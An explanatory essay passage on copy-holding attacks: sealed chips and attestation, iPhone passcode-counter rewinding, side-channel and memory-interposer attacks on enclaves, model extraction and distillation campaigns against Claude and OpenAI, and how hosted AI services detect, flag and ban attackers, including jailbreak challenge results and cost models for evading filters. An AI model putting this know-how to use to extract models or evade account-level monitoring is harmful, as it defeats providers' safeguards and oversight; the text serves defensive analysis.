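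The publishers' trade group, Video Games Europe, objects that many games are designed from the start to be online-only, and that the duty would make them too expensive to create. SimCity partly supports this, since its offline mode took more than six months of work. But Maxis was undoing decisions it had already made. A studio that knew from the start that it would have to release an offline version could make the client and server easier to combine. Other problems would remain, such as server code that the publisher licenses from another company and can't give away.

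The campaign collected 1,294,188 verified signatures for a European Citizens' Initiative, according to TechSpot's *Stop Killing Games lost its biggest battle despite 1.3 million signatures*. A million signatures oblige the European Commission to respond, but not to propose a law, and on 16 June 2026 it declined to propose one. It said it could not at this stage require publishers to keep games playable after withdrawing them from sale, and pointed to the exclusive rights that intellectual property law gives rights holders, according to Petryszyn (2026) in *To koniec nadziei graczy. Komisja Europejska odrzuciła Stop Killing Games*. Scott insists that change is still coming, according to Bailey (2026) in *EU rules against Stop Killing Games*. As of December 2026, EU law doesn't require a publisher to release its server or add an offline mode when it closes a game.

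## Sealed hardware that tries to restore query-only access

A publisher that keeps part of a game on a server has to run the server for as long as people play. In principle, it could instead ship that part inside a sealed chip. Customers would then hold the whole game, but they could only send inputs to the chip and read its answers, as they would with a server. This is the hardest case for the claim that holding a copy helps an attacker, because the attacker has the copy but is supposed to get only black-box access.

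A *smart card*, such as a bank card, contains a small computer that uses a secret key without ever outputting it. A *secure element* is a similar chip inside a phone or another device. A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the device's owner. iPhones have a secure element for payments and a separate processor, the Secure Enclave, that handles keys and passcodes (Draschbacher, 2026, *iOS Platform Security*). On servers, trusted execution environments are often called *enclaves*, and they protect a customer's program from the cloud company that runs the server, which is the possible attacker in this case.

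### Proving what code is running

Before a company sends a secret to a sealed processor, it needs to know that the processor is real, since ordinary software could imitate one. *Remote attestation* lets a device prove to a distant party what code it runs. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) describes three roles. The device is the *attester* and produces evidence about itself. The *verifier* checks the evidence, and the *relying party* uses the result to decide whether to trust the device.

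For example, a manufacturer may want to hide a machine-learning model from the customers who buy its devices. The protected part of the device sends evidence to the manufacturer's service. If the evidence is acceptable, the service releases either the model or a key that decrypts a copy already on the device.

The evidence typically includes hashes of the device's software, signed with a key inside the hardware. When the device starts, a program in read-only memory hashes the next program before running it, that program hashes the one after, and so on. Altered software therefore produces a different hash. But anyone who extracts the signing key can sign the hash of the correct software while running something else.

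Even when attestation works, the manufacturer checks a device only when that device requests the model, and doesn't see what the customer does with the model afterwards.

### Rewinding the passcode count

In December 2015 the FBI recovered an iPhone 5c from a terrorist suspect and couldn't unlock it. It asked Apple to write a version of the phone's operating system without some of the security features, and Apple refused. Several experts suggested copying the phone's memory chip to get unlimited guesses at the passcode. The FBI's director replied, "It doesn't work", and the FBI eventually got in some other way. *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) showed that copying the chip did work, with parts that cost less than $100.

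The iPhone 5c calculates its decryption key from the passcode and a secret number built into the main chip. No software can read this number, so a thief has to test every passcode on the original phone and can't copy the encrypted data to a faster computer to test them there. However, the phone keeps its record of wrong guesses in a separate, ordinary memory chip.

Skorobogatov removed the memory chip, which Apple had soldered and glued down, and connected it through a socket. He saved its contents, put it back, and entered six wrong passcodes, the most the phone allowed before a one-minute delay. Then he switched the phone off and restored the saved contents, which reset the count of failed attempts. Each cycle took about 90 seconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would take about 40 hours.

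Restoring the same chip repeatedly wears it out. A four-digit passcode needs at most 1,667 cycles, but a six-digit one can need over 160,000, far more than the few thousand rewrites such a chip can take. Skorobogatov therefore made working clones of the chip. His first copy hadn't started the phone, because the phone also read hidden pages of memory using commands he had missed. With several clones, he could restore one while testing passcodes on another. This cut the time for six guesses to 45 seconds, and the longest possible search to about 20 hours for four digits and three months for six.

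The iPhone 5c protected its secret number but not its counter. An attacker could restore the counter, as with one in an obfuscated program, and so make unlimited tries, though slowly.

### Counting inside the seal

Newer iPhones keep the count in a separate storage chip that can detect physical tampering. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes how this works in devices first released since autumn 2020:

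1. The Secure Enclave combines the passcode with the phone's secret number and sends the result to the storage chip.
2. The storage chip adds one to its counter.
3. If the counter has passed its limit, for example ten attempts on an iPhone, the chip erases the secret needed to unlock the data.
4. Otherwise it checks the result. If the passcode was right, it releases the secret and resets the counter to zero.

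The chip counts each guess before checking it. If it checked first, an attacker might be able to cut the power after a wrong guess but before the chip recorded the failure. Copying the phone's main memory no longer helps, because neither the counter nor the secret is stored there.

Android phones have a similar system. According to Android's *Weaver*, the secure hardware holds a random secret for each user and releases it only for the right PIN, pattern or password, within a limit on guesses. A recent version, Android 16 QPR2, made the default limit much stricter, as Android's *Rate limiting* explains:

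| Time since the first guess | Guesses under the old minimum standard | Guesses under the new default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 | 6 |
| 25 minutes | 50 | 8 |
| 24 hours | 110 | 12 |
| 5 years | 1,800 | 19 |

The new default allows no more guesses after 20 wrong ones. The old limit was reasonable for random PINs, but Android cites a study in which 100 guesses found 16.2% of real PINs and 35.5% of unlock patterns. Some phones now ignore repeats of a wrong guess to avoid locking out owners who keep making the same mistake.

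A manufacturer could still defeat its own counter by writing new software for the chip, much as the FBI wanted Apple to do. GrapheneOS, a project developing a security-focused version of Android, says that Google's Pixel phones have guarded against this since the Pixel 2. Their security chip won't install new firmware, even if it is correctly signed, until the owner has unlocked the phone. But attackers appear to have eventually found ways to exploit the Pixel 2's chip, and later the Titan M chip that replaced it.

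Like the hardware in one-time programs, a sealed counter limits guesses without letting the manufacturer see them. If a thief keeps the phone offline, the manufacturer won't learn about the attack and can't change the defences while it is going on.

### Measuring a chip's power use

A sealed chip may reveal more than its answers. Suppose a chip checks a four-digit PIN one digit at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess with a correct first digit takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker with a good timer can find the digits one at a time, in at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000. This is a *side channel*, a physical effect of a calculation that reveals something about secret values. Power use is another, because it depends slightly on the data the chip is processing. Side channels make an attacker's access grey-box.

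Manufacturers try to reduce these leaks. Apple says the Secure Enclave's encryption hardware resists timing and power analysis. The Secure Enclave also has circuits that stop it if the voltage or clock speed leaves the safe range, since an attacker might otherwise cause faults that bypass its checks.

In July 2025, Raspberry Pi invited people to extract an AES key from its RP2350, a cheap general-purpose chip, by measuring such leaks. Nobody had succeeded by February 2026, when the company removed some of the defences. Tattikota and Immler recovered every byte of the key and described how in *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (November 2026).

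Like many white-box programs, the encryption program masked its secrets by splitting them into shares. To save work, it used the same third share for all 16 bytes being encrypted, which the researchers think probably caused part of the leak. It also processed the bytes in a shuffled order so that an attacker couldn't tell when it was handling a particular one. Tattikota and Immler got around the shuffling by counting how often each voltage occurred within a stretch of the recording, regardless of when. They combined these counts with similar ones from the part of the program that chose the order, then tested which value of each key byte best explained the result.

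The attack needed a median of about 1.1 million traces per key byte, where a trace is a recording of the chip's power use during one encryption. At about 59 traces a second, recording that many takes just over five hours. The same traces may serve for many of the bytes, but half of the bytes needed more than five hours of recording. The researchers put the practical upper limit at 5 to 10 million traces, or one to two days.

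The setup took much longer than the measurements. The researchers replaced the board's power supply and clock, removed capacitors that smoothed out the voltage, and went through many versions of the setup before they got good recordings. The challenge program also signalled when each encryption took place, which is help an attacker might not have. The RP2350 has no security certification, so we can't infer from their result how long a bank card would resist a similar attack.

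Someone using Tattikota and Immler's method would still have to prepare and measure each new chip, whereas a finished tool such as Ledger's can attack one white-box program after another without laboratory work. Better tools could make the laboratory work easier, though. Tattikota and Immler say AI greatly amplified their abilities, although people still had to do the early engineering and supply the main ideas. They declined to give their software to the organisers, partly because a ready-made tool would let people sell key extraction as a service.

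An attempt counter can also prevent this kind of measurement, since an attacker can't record a million runs of an operation that the chip allows only ten times. But a chip that decrypts films or starts a computer has to work every time, so its manufacturer can't set such a strict limit.

### Reading encrypted memory

In 2025 researchers published three attacks on server enclaves that did not require opening the processor. An enclave's data travels between the processor and separate memory chips, and the processor encrypts it on the way. The attackers placed a small circuit board, called an *interposer*, between a memory module and its slot.

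| Attack | Type of memory | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Sensitive data from protected servers |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Second-hand electronics | A machine's attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel key that vouches for attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD system |

The figures for Battering RAM come from KU Leuven, and those for WireTap come from SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. KU Leuven researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier research had put the cost of interposer equipment at about $170,000.

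TEE.fail works because the servers' memory encryption is *deterministic*, which means that writing the same data to the same place always produces the same encrypted data. Intel's older enclaves on personal computers didn't have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, so Intel changed the design to support up to a terabyte.

The attackers can recover the private key without decrypting the memory, by watching the enclave create a single signature with ECDSA, the method that Sony misused. The program processes the signature's secret number *k* a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to choose an entry from a table. The attackers first learn what each table entry looks like when encrypted, then see which entry the program uses at each step, which reveals *k*. Once they have *k*, they can calculate the private key from the signature, as in the last step of the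 attack on Sony.

The attackers also need control of the server's operating system to route the right data through the one memory module they are watching. A company that runs the server already has that control.

Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the attack didn't change its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix. Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that attackers with physical access are exactly the people enclaves are supposed to protect against.

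The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud company to guard its buildings but worries about malware or a dishonest administrator working remotely. It doesn't help a customer who distrusts whoever holds the machine. Chuang and colleagues found several blockchain services with this problem, because they let strangers join with their own computers if those computers passed attestation. One of them, BuilderNet, handles millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could extract its secrets and profit by trading ahead of its users without being detected.

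Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with a software update. Some of the affected services have started checking that a machine is in a known data centre, or plan to accept only particular processors in secure locations. Those checks may work, but they protect the enclave by keeping it out of the attacker's possession, as an ordinary hosted service does.

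### When one key exposes other machines

Breaking one sealed device doesn't always endanger others. Each iPhone has its own secret key, so extracting it from one phone doesn't help unlock another. Apple also builds in a second key shared by every device with the same type of main chip. If someone extracted that key, anything protected by it alone would be exposed on all of those devices.

An attacker who extracts one machine's attestation key can do damage beyond that machine, even if every machine has a different key. With the Intel key from one machine, Chuang and colleagues could forge attestations for any computer, including one with no enclave. If a company sends the same AI model to every device that passes attestation, an attacker with one extracted key can pose as another customer's device and receive the model unprotected, without breaking the seal on anyone else's machine. A forged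 attestation doesn't expose secrets that are held only inside other devices.

All the machines that run the blockchain network Secret hold the same master key inside their enclaves. Chuang and colleagues attached an interposer to one machine's memory, extracted the machine's private key, and used it to get the master key without having to forge an attestation. This exposed the confidential data of the whole network. The company behind such a network could cancel a stolen attestation key if it learned of the theft, but using an interposer doesn't trigger an alert.

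A processor's design can also cause a key to be shared unintentionally. Intel's Gemini Lake processors store their individual enclave keys in encrypted form. In an earlier case, a researcher extracted some of these encrypted keys, but Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw* explained that they were useless without the Global Wrapping Key, a 128-bit key in the processor's circuitry. On 31 March 2026, a researcher announced that he had extracted that key too.

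An attacker still has to extract the encrypted keys from each processor, but can then decrypt them with the same wrapping key. Intel (2026) said that the researcher had physical access to machines that lacked security updates and the recommended settings, and that the problem affected only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh. Intel has since added a warning about one of the affected versions to its attestation service. A company that relies on attestation can now refuse those processors, but it would also refuse customers who never tampered with theirs.

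## Learning a hosted model from its answers

A company that doesn't trust sealed hardware can keep its model on its own servers and send customers only answers. But each answer gives away some information about the model, and someone who collects enough of them may end up with a copy. How close this is to having the original model depends on the kind of copy.

An *exact copy* has the same parameters as the original, so its holder has the model itself. A *functional copy* has different parameters but gives the same answer to nearly every input. That is enough for someone who wants to use the model without paying, but the copy may differ from the original on rare inputs, which are often the ones an attacker cares about. An *imitation* has similar abilities but may work quite differently inside. It can serve as a rival product, but its holder can't assume that the original shares its flaws.

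### Solving for the weights

An attacker can make an exact copy of a very simple model. Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how to do this by solving equations, and tried their attacks on two commercial services, BigML and Amazon. The easiest target is a *logistic classifier*, which multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant b to get a total t, and returns the probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). The attacker can undo the last step:

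ln(p / (1 − p)) = t = w1 x1 + w2 x2 + … + wd xd + b

The attacker chose the inputs and the service returned p, so only the d weights and b are unknown. Each query gives one linear equation in these unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to find them all.

For example, suppose a classifier has two inputs. The attacker submits (0, 0) and gets 0.269. Since ln(0.269 / 0.731) is −1, b must be −1. Submitting (1, 0) returns 0.731, which makes the total 1, so the first weight is 2. Submitting (0, 1) returns 0.378, which makes the total −0.5, so the second weight is 0.5. The attacker has the whole model after three queries.

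If the melanoma classifier worked this way, copying it would take 150,529 queries, or about 42 hours at one query per second. That is about half the number needed to estimate one gradient of a deep network by finite differences. An attacker who has a logistic classifier's weights knows how each pixel affects the total for any picture, whereas a deep network's gradient changes from picture to picture.

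If the service returned only the label, the attacker could take one picture with each label and repeatedly halve the distance between them to find the point where the label changes, which is where t = 0. About 20 queries locate this point to within a millionth of the original distance, and d such points determine the weights except for their overall scale. For the melanoma classifier, this takes about three million queries. The result is still a functional copy, because doubling every weight and b changes the probabilities but never the label. Tramèr and colleagues found attacks that use only labels less effective, but still potentially harmful.

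### One layer of a language model

Large language models have billions of parameters in many layers, and nobody knows how to recover them all from a model's answers. But Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two commercial models.

A language model has a vocabulary of *tokens*, which are words and pieces of words. To choose the next token, it turns the text so far into a list of h numbers, the *hidden vector*, and multiplies this by a fixed matrix W to get a score for every token:

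scores = W × hidden vector

A vocabulary may have 50,000 tokens or more, but every list of scores is a mixture of the same h columns of W, and h is often only a few thousand. If the attacker puts the scores from many prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix, its *rank* (the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others) rises with each new prompt until it reaches h, and then stops.

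Suppose a model has four tokens and a hidden size of 2. Three prompts produce the scores (1, 2, 3, 0), (3, 1, 4, 5) and (0, 1, 1, −1). The third list is 0.6 times the first minus 0.2 times the second. Any further list would also be a weighted sum of the first two, so the attacker can infer that the hidden size is 2 without seeing a hidden vector.

The lists also reveal W, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns. More queries can't remove this ambiguity, because a model with the columns mixed and the hidden vector adjusted to match would give identical scores.

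Carlini and colleagues extracted this matrix from OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20 and found hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. They also found the exact hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its full matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. They did not recover the earlier layers, which turn the text into the hidden vector, so they couldn't run any of these models themselves.

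OpenAI's service had shown customers only the few highest token scores, but customers could make any other token appear among them by raising its score. After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces, which they could do because they hosted the models. OpenAI, for example, stopped including customers' adjustments in the scores it reported.

### Training on the answers

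An attacker who wants a model's abilities doesn't need its parameters. In *distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry group, describes this as an efficient way to transfer skills to smaller models, and AI companies routinely do it with their own models. Distillation is disputed when a developer uses somebody else's model as the teacher against the owner's terms.

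In February 2026 Google reported a campaign that had sent Gemini over 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

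*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) reported much larger numbers. They cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives a daily average. The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume activity throughout the three months.

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
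| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

In June, Anthropic had told US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges by Alibaba between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two figures can't be added.

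These are enormous numbers of queries, but each account sent few enough to look fairly ordinary. On its busiest day, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of about one every 100 seconds per account. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports a campaign with even less activity per account, in which OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. That is an average of four prompts per user over two days, too few to exceed any sensible query budget.

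The companies therefore had to notice what the accounts had in common. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. A prompt that looks harmless alone becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic connected one campaign to Moonshot because details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

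Banning accounts didn't always end a campaign. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool of accounts. A lab can also train on answers without sending any queries itself, so limiting its queries can't prevent this. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had collected them from other people's conversations with Claude.

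### What the accused said

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published its report. In June, Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment from the Chinese state-run Global Times, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce responded in September, calling the US accusations groundless and describing distillation as a common practice that US companies also use (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry had taken a similar position on Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. CSET, a US research centre, notes in its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models while arguing that companies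 in both countries widely distil models.

Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that independent researchers also complained about a lack of evidence in the case of Kimi K3, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for linking Moonshot to the July campaign. Anthropic described the kinds of evidence it had, but outsiders can't check that evidence because the logs are on Anthropic's servers. A company can easily count its own traffic, so its totals are probably more reliable than its claims about who was responsible for the traffic. Neither shows how much the traffic improved anyone's model.

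### How much ability gets through

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* tries to estimate how much the February exchanges could have helped the companies that collected them. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, most of them by MiniMax. Olmo 3, an open model, used a 20-billion-token dataset for a comparable stage of training, so the collected data could have made a meaningful difference. But Interconnects warns that quantity is a crude measure, and that training on a teacher model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse for reasons that are hard to predict.

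How useful an answer is for training another model, called the student, depends partly on whether it includes the reasoning the original model writes out before it replies. In *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), removing the reasoning from the training data cut the student's score on maths problems from 67.8% to 31.4%, but didn't affect its ability to write code. OpenAI found that students trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security tasks than students trained on summaries, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026).

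Anthropic says its experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a student could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities from exchanges that hardly mentioned those subjects, and it says the teacher's safeguards don't carry over to the student. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation the core of the accused companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

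The claim that distillation can reproduce a model like Claude seems too strong on the public evidence. Jiang's results show that what a student learns varies a lot by task, and the accused companies first had to build capable models to train. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in the question. But a lab can benefit without reproducing Claude. If distillation saves it months of work on coding or reasoning, it has gained something Anthropic meant to keep, and it can run the resulting model on its own computers without Anthropic's limits.

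### Changing what the answers contain

The obvious defence is to send customers less of the model's reasoning. Customers now see a summary of Claude's reasoning and receive the full version only in encrypted form. But some campaigns found ways to make models reproduce the hidden text. In the campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the attackers obtained the reasoning by manipulating the model through ordinary requests. OpenAI emphasises that nobody broke its encryption or got into its databases.

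Both companies then changed their interfaces again. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts on its developer interface from editing the conversation before a piece of encrypted reasoning. It extended the rule to all accounts on that interface with Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's support pages, on its latest models only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. A distiller therefore can't easily carry transcripts from a banned account to a new one.

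Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new methods cut the amount of harvested data by around 90 to 99%. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's tests, attackers' success rate at extracting protected reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents such protections as one layer of defence, alongside detecting campaigns and banning accounts.

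These are large improvements, but cutting 151 million exchanges by 90% would still leave 15 million, nearly as many as all three companies in the February disclosure had together. A low average success rate can also hide one method that works well. Anthropic describes a lab that tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then built a bigger campaign on the few that succeeded. The 0.2% rate is reassuring only if OpenAI can find and block such methods before attackers scale them up.

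This protection harms honest customers. O'Shei argues that they need to see the reasoning because it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

### Practising on a similar model

An attacker who has no copy of the target may be able to use a similar model, called a surrogate, instead. They can study the surrogate in private, with full access to its internals, and then try what they learn on the hosted service. The surrogate may be an open model that anyone can download or one that the attacker trained on the target's answers. *Holistic risk assessment of inference attacks in machine learning* (2022) points out that stealing a model by training on its answers can enable attacks that normally require white-box access.

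The surrogate doesn't have to match the hosted model very closely. In the earlier example, the exact gradient let an attacker shift a classifier's score by about 7.5. Suppose the surrogate gives the right direction for 60% of the numbers in the picture, and all of them matter equally. The 40% that move the wrong way cancel out 40% that move the right way, so the score shifts by 20% of 7.5, or 1.5, which might be enough to change the label. At 50% agreement, the changes would cancel out completely and the score wouldn't shift.

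How often findings transfer varies widely. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot and colleagues trained a surrogate on the labels from a hosted classifier of handwritten digits. The hosted classifier misclassified 84% of the pictures they altered to fool the surrogate. Photographs are harder to attack this way. In the ResNet-50 attack described earlier, a surrogate's pattern brought quick success on half the pictures, but others still took thousands of queries.

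With language models, an attacker has less reason to expect a finding to transfer, because the hosted service may add filters and instructions that the surrogate lacks. Distillation might make a surrogate more similar to the hosted model. Moonshot and Alibaba release models that people can download, so if Anthropic's accusations are right, some of the available surrogates were trained partly on Claude's answers. It isn't clear how much more similar to Claude this makes them.

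A surrogate mainly weakens the host's ability to count and log requests, because most of the attacker's trials now happen where the host can't see them. The host can still refuse the few requests that reach it. It can also change the model or its filters while the attacker is working on the surrogate, and the attacker won't know whether an attack still works until they try it on the real service.

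## What a hosted AI service can see and refuse

An attacker who has practised on a surrogate still has to send the finished attack to the real service through an account, and the company that runs the service can examine both the account and the request. A filter that judges one request at a time makes little use of the account. In 2026 AI companies combine such filters with several measures that depend on knowing who sent a request and what else they have sent.

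### From sign-up to ban

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Particular uses or signs of abuse trigger the check, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026). The check can recognise a banned user who returns, provided they use their own ID, whereas a filter treats them like any new customer.

*Rate limits* cap how many requests an account can send in a given time. They apply whether or not a request seems harmful, so they also slow down an attacker whose requests all look innocent.

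The filters are usually *classifiers*, AI models trained to recognise forbidden content. A company can run one on the customer's request and another on the model's answer. The second catches harmful answers to harmless-looking questions. Anthropic may "block or modify model outputs" when a request breaks its rules, according to its policy as quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas. An attacker may learn less from a modified answer than from a plain refusal.

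If the company's staff discover a new way past the filter, they can search the stored request logs for earlier uses that the filter missed.

Staff can also compare many requests, as companies do to detect distillation campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes suspected job scammers who used ChatGPT to translate messages from supposed employers, with the same company names appearing across many conversations. Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns across accounts, and Qian says it exposed a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write search-engine spam.

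The company can ban an attacker who triggers the other measures, and the attacker then loses the account and whatever they spent on it. The company can also change any of these measures without notice. *Free tokens for sale*, an investigation by the login software company Okta, mentions a system that Anthropic built to detect account abuse in Asian time zones and then decided to remove because it had developed other methods. Anyone who had learned to avoid the old system would have to learn to avoid those methods instead.

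### The cost of a flagged request

Researchers usually measure a query attack by its total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure for a service that looks for bad content. Someone can upload a thousand holiday photographs to a social network without any trouble, but may lose the account after a few uploads that its filter classes as pornography. They therefore define the cost of an attack as

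cost = Q_total × c_0 + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter flags, c_0 is the small cost of sending any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. At that ratio, we can ignore the first term and count only flagged queries.

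An attack that needs more queries can still be better if the service flags fewer of them. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, an existing attack needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. A version redesigned to avoid flags needed 311 queries, but the detector flagged only 79. At the time, Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations. If an attacker abandoned each account at that point, the first attack would use up 25 accounts and the second 12.

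Rate limits still matter, because avoiding flags can take many more ordinary queries. The HopSkipJump attack needed 953 flagged queries and about 800 ordinary ones to fool an image classifier. Debenedetti and colleagues' redesigned version cut the flagged queries by about a third, but needed about 1,400 times as many ordinary ones, or 1.1 million. If each account were allowed seven flagged queries, the attacker would need 88 accounts instead of 137. But if each account were also limited to 1,000 ordinary queries a day, the attack would take nearly two weeks.

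Suppose an attacker is searching for a wording that gets past an AI service's filters. The search takes 10,000 flagged requests, and the company closes an account after 20 flagged requests. The attacker needs 10,000 / 20 = 500 accounts.

The price of 500 accounts depends mostly on what the company checks at sign-up. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, which lists what sellers charge to get a fake account past a text-message check. The index puts the typical price at around $0.50, and The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives the average for Facebook as $0.08. The nearest precedent for a biometric check is Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises to prove they were human. Qian reports that black-market sellers charged under $30 for a scan. One seller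 asked Okta's researchers for $40 for a ready-made account at an AI video service, but the offer was a fraud.

| What the attacker buys for each account | Price each | Price for 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message check, Facebook | $0.08 | $40 |
| Text-message check, typical | about $0.50 | about $250 |
| A stranger's iris scan | under $30 | under $15,000 |
| Ready-made AI video account (asking price) | $40 | $20,000 |

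None of these prices is for an account with a leading language model, and the first three leave out payment cards and labour. But the table suggests that checking only phone numbers does little to deter someone who wants to send 10,000 flagged requests. A check of the person's face and documents could cost the attacker dozens of times more. Someone with their own copy of the model would pay nothing for accounts, because nobody could cut off their access.

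The company could also close accounts sooner. If it allowed five flagged requests instead of 20, the attacker would need 2,000 accounts. But filters make mistakes. If one wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, a programmer who sends 200 requests a day would reach 20 flags in 100 days, and five flags in 25. To avoid banning such customers, the company has to disregard old flags or have someone review each account before closing it. Disregarding old flags gives a patient attacker more tries, as disregarding old failed logins does for someone guessing a password.

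A count of flagged requests also leaves out the successful request, which by definition was not flagged. Someone who learns a working method from another person, or develops it entirely on a surrogate, may never send a flagged request. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that training a surrogate on the target's answers might still require sending flagged requests, since the attacker would need examples of flagged content as well as ordinary content.

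### Noticing near-copies

A search for a successful attack often leaves a pattern in the queries, even when each one looks harmless. Someone who alters a photograph a little at a time to fool a classifier sends it hundreds of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary customers rarely do.

Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed in 2019 that a service should remember each customer's recent queries and raise an alarm when a new one is too similar to several earlier ones. A later system, Blacklight, reduces each picture to a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of earlier queries from all accounts, so switching accounts doesn't help the attacker. Its designers tested it against eight attacks in 2022, and it detected all of them, often after a handful of queries.

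In 2023 Ryan Feng and colleagues showed that attackers who adapt to similarity detectors can raise their success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%. These detectors may still catch people who use a standard attack unchanged, but we can't tell from the 2022 results how well they would work against a determined attacker.

These tests used pictures, and similarity is probably a weaker clue with language models, because two prompts can ask for the same thing in entirely different words. Honest customers also often send near-copies. For example, an app that summarises customer complaints might send the same instructions thousands of times a day, with a different complaint each time.

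### Safeguards under test

Some of the best public evidence on how well filters work comes from companies that pay people to defeat them. For its 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to get past prototype classifiers guarding a Claude model. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody found a single method that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions.

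The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more lenient version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge, one by using the same method on every level.

One complete success per 75,000 chats is a low rate, but it shows that a filter alone will eventually fail if enough people keep trying. The participants could fail as often as they liked without losing their accounts. If the company had flagged just one chat in ten and closed each account after 20 flags, each complete success would have used up about 375 accounts. But a real attacker may need an answer to only one question, and may work on it for much longer than a week. The figures are nearly two years old, and attackers now have more capable AI models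 to help them.

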